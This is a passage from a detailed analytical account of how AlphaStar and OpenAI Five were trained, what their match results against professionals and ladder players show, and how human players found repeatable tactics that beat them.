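Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the opponent has a large army hidden in the fog in half of all games. AlphaStar wins 10 per cent of those games and 90 per cent of the others. A value function limited to AlphaStar's own view would estimate 0 in both cases. A loss to the hidden army would then be a full point below the estimate, and training would make AlphaStar's recent actions less likely, although the army explains most of the loss. A value function that also receives the opponent's observations can estimate −0.8 when the army exists, so the loss is only 0.2 below the estimate.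 The accidental rewards and penalties would cancel out over very many games anyway, but the additional information lets the policy learn from far fewer games. In the researchers' experiments, removing the opponent's observations from the value function greatly reduced the win rate.

During training, AlphaStar's value function received the opponent's observations, which may have helped the policy learn which visible signs go with a hidden army. The policy itself never received those observations, so AlphaStar could not use them to see through the fog of war in a match. The extra input also made the value function unsuitable for look-ahead during play. A search program in the style of AlphaZero uses a value function to evaluate the positions it simulates, and using AlphaStar's this way would first have required a guess at everything the opponent could see.

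### Rewards for following human strategies

Reinforcement learning could easily have narrowed AlphaStar's play, for example to ground units alone. To prevent this, the researchers often gave the network a z from a randomly chosen human game and rewarded it for following the strategy that z described.

DeepMind rewarded AlphaStar for following a strategy taken from a human game, called *z*, and measured how closely it did so in two ways. For the opening, it used the *edit distance*, the number of insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one build order into the other. If the human player built a Pylon, a Gateway, an Assimilator and a Cybernetics Core, and AlphaStar left out the Assimilator, the distance is 1. For the rest of the game, it used the *Hamming distance*, the number of entries in which two lists differ. If the human game included a Stargate and an Oracle, a type of aircraft,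 and AlphaStar produced neither, the distance is 2. Each type of reward was active with a probability of 25 per cent. When *z* included aircraft, these rewards could make it worthwhile for AlphaStar to keep building them through many early defeats, until the policy had learned to use them.

In other games, the network trained without z and was free to choose its own strategy. In all games, a penalty grew as the network's action probabilities moved away from those of the network trained by imitation. AlphaStar could depart from human habits if this improved its results enough to outweigh the penalty.

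When the network played with z, it was given a build order to carry out while responding to the opponent, so it did not have to choose one by weighing the consequences. The rewards for following z also gave feedback early in the game, when the final result is hardest to connect to any one action. They resembled OpenAI Five's rewards for gold and towers in this respect, but they rewarded doing what a particular person had done rather than events that players generally consider good.

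### The league

AlphaStar learned a wide range of strategies by imitation, but it still needed opponents that would test them. Ordinary self-play can cycle through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. *Fictitious self-play* avoids this by choosing opponents at random from all past versions of the program. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average of the resulting strategies approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, at which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. In practice, fictitious self-play wastes many games on weak old versions, and DeepMind found that it did not produce strong StarCraft players.

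The researchers instead chose opponents according to how hard they were to beat. If x is the agent's win rate against an opponent, a function f(x) gives that opponent a weight. The probability of drawing opponent B is

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C),

where the sum covers all the candidates C. The usual weight was (1 − x)^p, with a positive number p that determines how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. The reconstruction by Liu and colleagues uses p = 2 for this purpose. For agents that were struggling, the weight x(1 − x) favoured opponents of about their own strength. With three possible opponents, the two rules give these results:

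| Win rate against the opponent | Weight (1 − x)² | Share of games | Weight x(1 − x) | Share of games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

The squared rule matters most when a single opponent has found a weakness. Suppose an agent wins 95 per cent of its games against 99 past players but only 10 per cent against one more. If it chose opponents with equal probability, it would meet that player in 1 per cent of its games, and learning to beat that player would raise its average win rate by less than one point. Under the squared rule, about 77 per cent of its games are against that player, so the agent has to correct the weakness instead of making up for it with wins against others.

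The league trained twelve agents at the same time, four for each race:

- The three *main agents* were the ones that would later play against people. They played 35 per cent of their games against current main agents and 50 per cent against past players of every kind, chosen by difficulty. The remaining 15 per cent were against old main agents that they could no longer beat and against past exploiters, if any of these still caused trouble.
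- The three *main exploiters* trained to beat the current main agents and nothing else. If they won less than 20 per cent of their games, they spent half their time on easier, earlier versions. Once an exploiter beat all three main agents in more than 70 per cent of games, or had trained for four billion steps, the system saved a copy and returned the exploiter to the weights learned by imitation.
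- The six *league exploiters* looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. They trained against all past players, and each time the system saved a copy, there was a 25 per cent chance that it also returned them to the imitation weights.

Saved copies stayed in the league as fixed opponents, and after 44 days the league contained almost 900 of them. An exploiter did not have to be good at StarCraft in general. Even a risky early attack that any prepared player could stop was useful if the main agent was unprepared for it.

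In the league's games, Vinyals and colleagues counted about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter. In each cycle, A beat B, B beat C and C beat A at least 70 per cent of the time. Only about 200 cycles consisted entirely of main agents. Newer main agents consistently beat older ones, as one would expect if they were learning to cope with the exploiters' strategies rather than exchanging one weakness for another.

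League training gave AlphaStar some of the benefits that a search program gets from looking ahead. If exploiters repeatedly raided a main agent's workers in training, the agent could learn to keep some troops at home without predicting a raid during the match. Such habits prepared it only for attacks that appeared in the league, or ones similar enough for the same responses to work. Exploiters were more likely to find attacks close to those people already used, because they were repeatedly reset to human-like play and had limited time to depart from it.

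In the earlier league, which produced the agents that played TLO and MaNa, agents had individual goals, such as beating one particular competitor or building more of a certain unit. For each game, DeepMind drew a different agent from the mixture of agents that was hardest to exploit. Some of the variety the two professionals faced therefore came from changing agents between games rather than from one network changing its strategy. The later version had a single network for each race.

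### How much of the strategy came from people

Liu counts three uses of human data: the initial imitation, the reward for following z, and the penalty for departing from the imitation policy. He objects that the last two encourage AlphaStar to copy people instead of exploring new tactics. DeepMind argues that without prior knowledge, even a diverse league would have had "almost no chance" of developing successful strategies. Its experiments support this, since an agent trained without human data remained weaker than the game's easiest built-in opponent. However, DeepMind tried this only in a shorter training run, so the result does not establish that learning from scratch is impossible.

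People supplied most of the starting repertoire, including sensible openings, useful combinations of units and ordinary responses to what a scout finds. Reinforcement learning then changed how often AlphaStar used these elements and how well it executed them. It also produced some less common choices. The professional player Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, who advised the project, credited AlphaStar with "strategies and a style that are entirely its own". During the earlier league, agents gave up risky early attacks and began to build more workers than a base normally needs. AlphaStar rose from the top 16 per cent of players to Grandmaster after the imitation stage, so copying average play can't explain its final strength. The rise alone doesn't show how much was due to better strategy and how much to better control.

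On the official server AlphaStar played without z, so no human build order guided its opening, and the network chose each step from its observations, memory and weights. Those weights still reflected its practice with z, but the variety of the human openings largely failed to carry over. Liu examined 90 of the final version's games and found that the strategies for each race were nearly the same from game to game. In 93.3 per cent of its games, the Zerg network founded a second base and then attacked with Ravagers, a ranged ground unit. He attributes the lack of variety to the league, which trains a policy to do as well as possible against a mixture of opponents. If one opening does well against nearly all of them, training does little to preserve the others.

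## Results against professionals and ranked players

OpenAI Five won 19 of the 24 games that Berner and colleagues list as its major matches, and all five losses came in August 2018. AlphaStar beat two professionals 10–0 in December 2018 and lost one game to one of them in January 2019. Its final version then played 90 rated games against people who did not know which of their opponents was a program. Vinyals and colleagues report the AlphaStar results, and *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019), written for AI Impacts, gives the dates of the games against professionals.

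| Program | Date | Opponent | Program's score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| OpenAI Five | 6 June 2018 | Internal team | 2–0 | Same heroes on both sides, several couriers, no invisibility |
| OpenAI Five | 6 June 2018 | Audience team | 2–0 | As above |
| OpenAI Five | 5 August 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 2–1 | Several couriers; audience chose the program's heroes in game 3 |
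| OpenAI Five | 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 | Several couriers |
| OpenAI Five | 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming; "Chinese Legends" | 0–1; 0–1 | Line-ups fixed in advance |
| OpenAI Five | 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 | Line-ups fixed in two games |
| AlphaStar | 12 December 2018 | TLO | 5–0 | Protoss only, one map, no camera limit; not TLO's usual race |
| AlphaStar | 19 December 2018 | MaNa | 5–0 | Protoss only, one map, no camera limit |
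| OpenAI Five | 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 | One fixed line-up, one draft, two games with the same heroes on both sides |
| AlphaStar | 24 January 2019 | MaNa | 0–1 | Protoss only, prototype with a camera limit |
| OpenAI Five | 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 | Drafted |
| OpenAI Five | 13 April 2019 | OG | 2–0 | Drafted |
| AlphaStar | Summer 2019 | Ranked players in Europe | Ratings: Protoss 6,275, Terran 6,048, Zerg 5,835 | Camera and action limits, four maps, 30 games per race |

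The 2–0 win over OG is weak evidence by itself, since a team with an even chance in each game would win 2–0 a quarter of the time. The longer record is more convincing because OpenAI Five won all twelve listed games from October 2018 onwards, which would happen about once in 4,000 attempts if every game were even. This comparison is rough because the opponents differed in strength and OpenAI kept training the program between matches.

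The conditions also became more demanding. In the early matches, each team had several couriers instead of one. On 18 August 2018, OpenAI switched to a single courier and removed observations labelled "cheating" in its change log, apparently information that a human player could not have had. These advantages may have contributed to the wins before that date, but not to the later ones. OpenAI moved the program to a new version of Dota 2 only eight days before the match against OG, so the program had little time to train with the changed items and abilities.

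AlphaStar's ten wins in December are weak evidence of how it would do in a longer contest with the same opponent. DeepMind changed agents between games, so what TLO and MaNa learned about one agent was of limited use against the next. The agents that played MaNa were also much stronger than those that had played TLO a week earlier, and by Korzekwa's count won 94 per cent of the training games between the two groups.

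### How AlphaStar got its ladder rating

Battle.net, the official StarCraft II server, gives every ranked player a match-making rating (MMR), which rises with wins and falls with losses. Vinyals and colleagues used these ratings to test three versions of AlphaStar: one trained only by imitation, one after 27 days of league training and one after the full 44 days.

AlphaStar played under anonymous account names. Most players had opted in to the experiment, and Battle.net selected AlphaStar's opponents from among them. AlphaStar played on only four of the seven maps then in use, because Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks earlier and DeepMind did not retrain it for the new maps. Human players are also allowed to limit themselves to four maps.

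The imitation version started from a new account and played 30 games for each race. The midpoint version was due to play 60, but its anonymity was compromised after 50, so DeepMind stopped the test while the program's rating was still rising. Korzekwa describes how players could recognise the program from recordings because it never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts that practically every strong player uses to select units. The midpoint version nevertheless reached the top 0.5 per cent.

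For the final version, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts to make it harder to identify. These accounts started with ratings drawn from the midpoint results, and 30 games might not have been enough for Battle.net's gradual updates to correct a bad starting value. The researchers therefore calculated the rating directly from the results, using Blizzard's formula for the chance that a player rated r beats an opponent rated rᵢ:

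P(win) ≈ Φ((r − rᵢ) / 568).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. It gives a player a 50 per cent chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about 70 per cent when the player is 300 points ahead. AlphaStar's rating is the value of r that makes its wins and losses most probable. As a check, the researchers applied the method to TLO's latest 200 games and obtained 6,334, almost the same as the 6,336 that Battle.net reported on average.

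The formula also predicts that, against TLO himself, the Protoss version would win 46 per cent of games, the Terran version 31 per cent and the Zerg version 19 per cent. These estimates are rough, because 30 games leave a standard error of at least 130 points in each rating. The Protoss version may well have been as strong as TLO, but the Zerg version was almost certainly weaker. Before DeepMind published the ratings, Korzekwa had judged from recordings that AlphaStar beat most Grandmasters but would not be the favourite in a rematch with TLO.

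Because AlphaStar played anonymously, its opponents played normally instead of experimenting with tricks against a machine. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that, for the same reason, the ratings do not directly measure how vulnerable AlphaStar would be to someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

### Style of play

Early in training, according to Berner and colleagues, OpenAI Five put large group fights ahead of collecting resources for later. This could win games quickly, but if the opponents avoided early fights, the program fell behind and could not recover. The game lengths in August 2018 fit this pattern. Its three wins that month took 17 to 25 minutes, and its five losses took 36 to 52. By October it could also win long games, and two of its victories over Team Lithium took more than 48 minutes.

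Later versions of OpenAI Five gave more of the team's resources to the strongest heroes, as human teams do. These versions also pressed their advantage when well ahead, and avoided fights and gathered resources when behind. In the first game against OG, OpenAI Five lost three heroes in quick succession after about five minutes. At around 18 minutes, it killed three of OG's heroes, gathered all its own in the middle lane and advanced. The first game lasted 38 minutes and the second 21.

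OpenAI Five still differed from human players in some ways. Professionals tend to assign each hero to an area of the map and change this only occasionally, while OpenAI Five moved heroes across the map much more often. It attacked with badly wounded heroes when people would have been cautious, and these risks seemed well chosen. It also used up items and powerful spells quickly, including slow-recharging spells that human players often save for a better opportunity.

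These traits do not show how the program made its decisions. Switching from fighting to gathering resources when behind could reflect planning for the later game or a learned habit. Using a spell early might mean that the program overlooked a better opportunity later, or that it had learned in training that waiting rarely helps. Berner and colleagues also suspect that their shaped rewards influenced the program's style of play.

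AlphaStar's December agents strongly favoured particular units. A report on a StarCraft community site, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, describes one agent that built many Disruptors, whose explosions also hurt friendly troops, and others that relied on Stalkers. Stalkers can learn to "blink", or teleport a short distance, so a player with very precise control can pull each one out of a fight just before it dies. The agents sometimes damaged their own army with Disruptors or attacked defended high ground, which usually favours the defender, and still overpowered their opponents. Their control may have made up for poor decisions, but an attack that would be a mistake for a person could be a reasonable choice for a program with such control.

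On the ladder, AlphaStar also built careful walls of buildings to protect its base. In an interview for Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI*, Oriol Vinyals, who led the project with David Silver, attributed the walls to reinforcement learning and "especially" to the exploiters, since an exploiter would probably have slipped through any gap. If he is right, AlphaStar could have learned the habit from training games in which enemies did run through.

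Professionals disagreed about the quality of AlphaStar's decisions. DeepMind's adviser Schwimer thought its unusual play raised the question of how much of the game professionals had explored. Joshua "RiSky" Hayward, the top British StarCraft player, found that it often failed to make the most efficient strategic choices.

### Speed and control

The December games prompted the objection that AlphaStar had won through mechanics (the speed and precision of its control) rather than strategy. The agents could see everything outside the fog of war at once, without moving a camera, and they gave exact commands directly to the game instead of using a mouse. DeepMind's announcement, quoted in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, had nevertheless described professional match conditions "without any game restrictions".

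StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM), and by this measure AlphaStar looked slower than MaNa. Korzekwa found that in their second game, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM and MaNa 270. Over five seconds, AlphaStar peaked at 495 APM and MaNa at 615. However, MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between his workers and his main building without giving them new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably decided the game, while it moved units into position, concentrated fire on vulnerable targets and used abilities that lifted enemy units off the ground.

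To find out how fast people are in combat, Korzekwa examined 15 tournament games involving professionals known for their speed. They often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat, but their combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350. He found no clear case above about 450 after discounting unnecessary clicks and orders unrelated to the fight, and one player won with a combat peak of 215. AlphaStar had a combat peak of nearly 500 or more, with perfect accuracy, in each of its five wins against MaNa.

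Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won because of its speed, though he considered the question harder to settle than many critics did. He judged by eye which moments counted as combat, he was not an expert player, and his software misplaced some events by a few seconds. His figures are strong evidence that AlphaStar was faster than a person in the fights that mattered, but they are not enough to establish that a slower version would have lost.

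A reader of the online forum copy of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* offered a different explanation, that people can move a mouse fast enough to make such moves but cannot work out the right ones in time. If so, part of AlphaStar's advantage came from fast decisions rather than fast input, as one would expect from a program that does not search. This would still be an advantage in handling a battle, so it is little evidence of whether AlphaStar had chosen the right army.

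Before the ladder games, DeepMind changed the conditions so that AlphaStar had to move a camera and received little more than the owner and position of enemy units outside its view. It kept some unusual abilities, such as selecting its own units anywhere on the map. Compared with a person, it could aim more accurately at places outside the camera view but less accurately at places within it.

A new cap allowed at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 per minute, and Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that further limits applied over longer periods. The cap is within the range that Korzekwa measured for professionals in combat, but the comparison still favours AlphaStar somewhat because the human figures include repeated and wasted clicks. By the game's count, which also includes repetitions, AlphaStar averaged 200 actions per minute with Terran, 205 with Protoss and 259 with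 Zerg, while its human opponents averaged 260, 234 and 317. In short training runs, DeepMind found that raising the cap made the program weaker, so more speed alone would not necessarily have improved it.

Its reactions were not unusually fast either. AlphaStar acted about 110 milliseconds after each observation and waited 370 milliseconds on average before the next one. It would therefore take roughly 300 milliseconds or more, on average, to respond to an event at a random moment. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to a visual signal in a laboratory, and probably longer in a game.

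TLO, who had lost all five of his games in December, thought the new conditions were fair. He wrote that AlphaStar had "excellent and precise control", but at a level that a human could theoretically achieve. It also failed to keep track of everything when he attacked in several places at once. TLO had played both versions, so he could judge the difference better than most observers, but he had also advised DeepMind on the limits and was an author of the *Nature* paper. Korzekwa's independent impression supports him on speed. He checked recordings of games against suspected AlphaStar accounts, and their action rate peaked at 380 APM, outside combat.

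The ladder ratings are better evidence of good decisions than the December wins, because bursts of superhuman speed can no longer explain the results. The ratings may still partly reflect superior control, since AlphaStar never misclicked.

In Dota 2, each player controls only one hero, so reaction time matters more than the number of actions. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than people do in laboratory tests, and its reactions never slowed down. It also did not need to look around the map for information. Berner and colleagues did not believe that such differences significantly biased the comparison, but they did not measure the effect.

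The reduced hero pool affected strategy more than control. With only 17 of the 117 heroes available, OG could not use what it knew about the rest, while OpenAI Five had trained on the heroes that could appear. The win is therefore evidence that OpenAI Five made strong decisions in a smaller game, which required less varied strategic knowledge than professionals need for the full game.

Korzekwa concluded from AlphaStar's results that either AI could plan for the long term and balance competing priorities, or some tasks that seem to require these abilities do not require them, at least not at a high level. The match results are consistent with both possibilities.

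### What "top human level" means

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, in a best-of-three match with a reduced hero pool. OG had won the title at the yearly championship nearly eight months earlier, in August 2018, and may no longer have been the strongest team. OpenAI Five's wins over Alliance, SG Esports and Team Lithium, and its 99.4 per cent win rate in the public Arena later that month, support the claim that it played this version of the game at a professional level or better.

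OpenAI Five had no rating on a human ladder, and those results do not place it at a particular rank among human players. OpenAI estimated that the program's opponents on 5 August 2018 were better than 99.95 per cent of Dota players. It measured the program's progress with the TrueSkill rating system, on which random play scored 0, a simple scripted program scored about 105 and the version that beat OG scored 254. These ratings came from games between programs, so OpenAI could use them to track improvement but not to determine how many people were stronger than the program.

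AlphaStar's three final versions were rated above 99.8 per cent of about 90,000 ranked players on the European server. On average they fell within the top 0.15 per cent, or about 135th place, which would fall within the Grandmaster league of the top 200 players in each region. Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II* described AlphaStar as having beaten "all but the very best humans". David Churchill, a computer scientist who organises tournaments for StarCraft programs, said that AlphaStar was not even close to the level of a world champion.

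Korzekwa (2020) dated superhuman play in StarCraft from 2018 and noted how quickly AlphaStar could give commands. The wins over TLO and MaNa could justify that date for a narrow version of the game, without human limits on speed and vision. Under the 2019 conditions, "superhuman" would be wrong, because more than a hundred players in Europe alone had higher ratings than AlphaStar.

The *Nature* paper does not report a match between the final AlphaStar and a reigning champion. Shortly after DeepMind announced the Grandmaster result, visitors to BlizzCon, Blizzard's fan convention, queued to play AlphaStar and lost, according to the news item *Take That, Humans!*. These games add little to the ladder ratings as evidence of AlphaStar's strength against top professionals.

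A later program, StarCraft Commander, may have achieved more than AlphaStar. Like AlphaStar, it learned by imitation and then reinforcement. *SCC* (2021) reports that it beat Grandmaster players in test matches and top professionals at a live event, and that it needed about a tenth of the computation used in earlier work. Victories over top professionals would be a stronger result than a ladder rating, but without a rating under comparable conditions, they do not establish that it was better than AlphaStar.

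After the match against OG, OpenAI trained a stronger Dota program called Rerun. It started from random weights in May 2019 and used the final version of the training system throughout. After two months, with about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, Rerun won more than 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five. The same method could therefore produce a much stronger program than the one that beat the world champions, although this result does not guarantee an equal advantage over people.

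## How human players beat the programs

A tactic that beats the same program repeatedly is more informative than a single win, because it points to a kind of situation that the program handles badly. A single win may only mean that the human played better that day. People found repeatable tactics against OpenAI's one-on-one Dota bot in 2017 and against OpenAI Five in 2019. Their wins in between are harder to interpret because the programs were still being trained or had just been switched to new rules.

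### The one-on-one bot of 2017

The bot that beat Dendi on stage controlled one hero against one human opponent. Four days before that match, on 7 August 2017, it lost a game to the professional Pajkatt. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) attributes the defeat to his unusual early purchase of a magic wand. The wand gains a charge when a nearby enemy casts a spell, and its owner can use the charges to recover health. Pajkatt lured the bot into a fight, healed himself with the wand and other items, and won.

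OpenAI picked the items for the bot's training games from a list of a few dozen combinations, none of which included an early wand. The bot was usually very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent who could heal with a wand early in the game. OpenAI added the wand combination to the list and continued training. Three days later SumaiL, one of the best one-on-one players, lost all six of his games to the newest version and called it unbeatable, though he won two of three games against the previous day's version.

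At the same championship, OpenAI let visitors play more than 1,000 games against the bot and try to beat it by any means. In one successful trick, a player went behind the bot's towers just as its new creeps appeared there and provoked them, so that they chased him instead of marching down the lane. He repeated this with every wave until dozens of creeps were following him around the map. The bot's tower eventually fell, presumably because his own creeps could reach it unopposed.

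Other visitors bought Orb of Venom and Wind Lace, which made them much faster than the bot at the start, and used their speed to kill it early. Several highly rated players relied on skill rather than a trick, killing it in the opening moments by landing three to five spells in quick succession. Some tricks failed, including an attempt to distract the bot with a courier.

The creep trick is the most relevant to planning because it works slowly. A player who thought about where it was leading would have had plenty of time to stop the intruder or protect the tower. The bot did neither well enough to save the tower. OpenAI expected that it could fix such weaknesses by adding the missing situations to training, as it had done for the problem with the wand. But it warned that this would not be enough for the five-player game, where a program would have to "handle totally weird and wacky situations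 it's never seen".

### OpenAI Five's losses in August 2018

OpenAI Five's first loss, on 5 August, reveals little about how it played, because the audience had chosen its heroes. According to GosuGamers, people deliberately picked a line-up of only "cores", heroes who need a lot of gold to become strong. One team can rarely collect enough for five of them. The program estimated its chances as very poor from the start, though its estimate climbed to 17 per cent at one point. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reports that MoonMeander, one of the human players, thought people could beat the program by using fog, items and abilities in unexpected ways, but not by better mechanics.

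Four days later, the professional team Secret lost a game in 17 minutes and then won two, in 49 and 39 minutes. Berner and colleagues report only the results. Team Secret may have learned from the first game how to survive the program's early attacks, while the program did not adapt between games. But there were only three games, each with a new draft, so chance is an equally good explanation.

OpenAI Five lost twice at The International, Dota's yearly championship. At the start of the first defeat, against the Brazilian team paiN Gaming, its heroes circled in apparent confusion. They then did well in fights but lost towers, according to a reporter for The Register (2018), who blamed a lack of long-term strategy. OpenAI acknowledged that the program had recovered in the middle of the game and then lost to "high-level strategic pushes".

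The second opponents were a group of Chinese star players. The Register (2018) reported that the two sides were about even after 23 minutes. OpenAI Five lost two towers while its heroes were fighting Roshan, who drops an item that brings a dead hero back to life. The human team then won the larger fights and built a big lead in gold. WIN.gg, an esports site, also noted that the program spent too much time at Roshan's pit and that it placed its wards, items that reveal part of the map, badly.

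In both games, OpenAI Five roughly kept pace in kills but rarely in gold, and it fell behind when it had to move around the map and take objectives, according to PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* (2018). The human players took time to trap its heroes in positions they didn't know how to escape. The Wire found the heroes' coordination flawless in group fights but noticed that they stayed together when they didn't need to. This habit could account for much of the team's weakness in gold and objectives, since five heroes in one place win fights but can gather gold and defend towers only there.

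OpenAI Five may have learned its high-pressure style under different rules. Until six days before the championship, every hero had its own invulnerable courier, which kept bringing items that restored health. OpenAI attributed the style to these couriers, because they let heroes keep attacking when they would normally have had to retreat. The style was less suitable once the whole team shared one courier. But OpenAI did not believe that the change had caused the losses, and called for more training, bug fixes and the removal of the remaining scripts.

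OpenAI Five improved with more training. By the time of the championship, it had about 10,000 years of play, less than a quarter of its eventual total. OpenAI attributed the program's victory over OG the following April to eight times as much training computation. The April version won 99.9 per cent of its games against the August version, although the older one was at a disadvantage because it had trained on an earlier release of Dota 2. The later versions also won without look-ahead, so the lack of it alone cannot have caused the August defeats.

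### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

In his live rematch in January 2019, MaNa faced a camera-limited AlphaStar prototype that DeepMind had trained for only seven days (DeepMind, 2019). The prototype started stronger but then made blunders that MaNa could exploit, according to Brown in *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*.

MaNa relied mainly on drops, attacks in which an aircraft unloads ground troops inside the enemy's base. He sent a warp prism, a Protoss transport, with a pair of Immortals to the edge of AlphaStar's base, and AlphaStar brought its army home to deal with them. The transport picked up the Immortals and left, then returned when the army set out again. Meanwhile, MaNa scouted carefully, saw that AlphaStar was relying on Stalkers, and built more Immortals, which are very effective against Stalkers. His army eventually overpowered AlphaStar's.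 One viewer commented in a discussion thread started by gwern that AlphaStar "cannot deal with warp prism drop harass".

Bringing the army home is a reasonable response to the first drop. By the third, a player who expected another would leave a few units at home and attack with the rest. AlphaStar's repeated retreats look like a learned habit, triggered by enemies in the base and unaffected by the earlier drops. Its LSTM could have stored information about those drops, but training had evidently not made that information influence its decisions enough.

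Several other things had changed since December, however. The program now had to divide its attention between parts of the map, which makes drops harder to handle, and it had little time to learn to use the camera. MaNa had played five games against earlier agents and knew what kind of opponent he faced. One game isn't enough to separate these influences. DeepMind had estimated the prototype's rating at over 7,000, nearly as high as the version without a camera. But this estimate came from games against other programs, and such games can't reveal a weakness that none of the programs exploits.

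DeepMind later added exploiters to the league to find such weaknesses. TLO could still overload the final AlphaStar with simultaneous attacks, and Vinyals and colleagues warn that the delays between its observations could make it react late to unexpected situations. A player who knew how little the Zerg version varied its strategy could also have prepared a counter before the game.

Opponents on the ladder could not study AlphaStar over repeated games because it played anonymously. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that its rating does not directly measure how it would do against someone who played it repeatedly. A prepared opponent might have done much better than the rating suggests, or might have found that training against exploiter agents had already removed its obvious weaknesses.

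### The Arena

OpenAI knew that people could exploit its one-on-one bot, so in April 2019 it held a public trial, called OpenAI Five Arena, to find out how exploitable OpenAI Five was. Before the trial started, Irpan wrote that he fully expected somebody to find a "cheese" strategy, meaning a trick that the program had trouble handling.

OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams. It won 99.4 per cent of them, losing 42 games to 29 teams. But of its 7,215 wins, 3,140 were games the human players abandoned. Some left after an unfavourable draft, before play had begun. Berner and colleagues counted all of these as wins because OpenAI Five never abandoned a game itself, and they note that a few players probably left for technical or personal reasons. Without the abandoned games, the program won 4,075 of 4,117, or about 99.0 per cent. This figure probably understates the program's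 strength slightly, since people mostly abandon games they are losing.

| What is counted | Number | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Games won, including abandoned ones | 7,215 of 7,257 | 99.4% |
| Completed games won | 4,075 of 4,117 | 99.0% |
| Teams that never beat OpenAI Five | 3,164 of 3,193 | 99.1% |
| Players who never beat OpenAI Five | 14,904 of 15,019 | 99.2% |

OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of its online games, though Vinyals and colleagues write that it defeated 99.4 per cent of online players, and Berner and colleagues use a similar phrase in one place. The number of players in the table comes from WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*, and the number who won, 115, from GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*.

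The first human victory came after 459 games, a little over six hours into the event. ONE Esports identifies the winners as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, who won in 45 minutes. The 115 winning players had an average rating of about 6,500. OpenAI had placed a rating of 5,000 at roughly the 95th percentile, so most of them were very strong players, though not world champions. Even teams that won at least once won only 24 per cent of their games, according to GamesBeat, so their 42 wins must have come from about 175 games.

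One team found a way to beat OpenAI Five reliably and won ten games in a row. A team with anything like the average chance of winning could not have done this. Even a team with an even chance in every game would win ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts, and one with a 1 per cent chance would practically never do it. If those ten were all of the team's wins, the other 28 teams that beat the program shared 32 wins. At least 24 of them won only once, which could happen through an unusually good game.

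ONE Esports describes the players' method as *split-pushing*. They avoided group fights with OpenAI Five and advanced along another lane, destroying buildings there. They also "cut" the opposing creeps, killing them before they could get near the human base. Dota 2 has a rule called backdoor protection, which makes buildings much harder to destroy when no enemy creeps are nearby. OpenAI Five's heroes could march to the human base together, but without creeps they made little progress against its buildings.

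The players attacked a building, used invisibility to escape when the program's heroes came after them, and then attacked somewhere else. They also bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they had cleared a path to OpenAI Five's ancient, they could destroy it before the program's heroes got back to defend it.

Only ONE Esports reports these tactics. GamesBeat and WIN.gg confirm the ten-game streak but not how the team achieved it. The description is plausible because others had noticed the same weakness. The Wire had remarked on the heroes' reluctance to split up eight months earlier. According to The Register's *OpenAI retires its Dota-2 playing bots after crushing e-sport pros* (2019), OG player N0tail said after losing that his team had needed to split the bots up. The extra training between August and April made the program strong enough to beat OG but apparently did not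 remove this weakness.

### Chollet's criticism and the reply

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, used the Arena in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* as evidence that OpenAI Five lacked general ability. He argued that although the program had trained on 45,000 years of play, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably within days. He thought a system with enough training data could reach almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so a high level of skill was poor evidence of intelligence. He measured intelligence by how efficiently a system learns to deal with situations that neither it nor its designers prepared for.

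Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, drew a more favourable conclusion. He told GamesBeat that the Dota community had worked together to list every weakness, and that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" typical of hand-written game bots. The results support him on this point, since nearly all teams that tried lost, even though players exchanged ideas on Reddit and Discord throughout the event. Split-pushing against OpenAI Five evidently took considerable skill, unlike the creep trick against the 2017 bot.

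Chollet's claim is about whether a reliable method existed, and Brockman's is about how many people could use it. The ten-game streak supports Chollet, although his plural "players" is an overstatement, since only one team managed a long streak. The overall win rate is weak evidence against him, because teams played just over two games each on average, hardly enough to study an opponent, and most of the 3,193 teams would have lost to professionals anyway. Exploitability depends on the best result that a determined opponent can achieve, and the average is a poor measure of that. With several months to practise against the same version, instead of four days, more teams might have learned the method or found an easier one.

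### Why the weaknesses existed and persisted

The team with ten wins could repeat its method because every opponent in the Arena played the same version of OpenAI Five. OpenAI had switched training off, according to WIN.gg. The network's LSTM kept information about events during a game but not from one game to the next. The human players could discuss a game and try something new in the next one.

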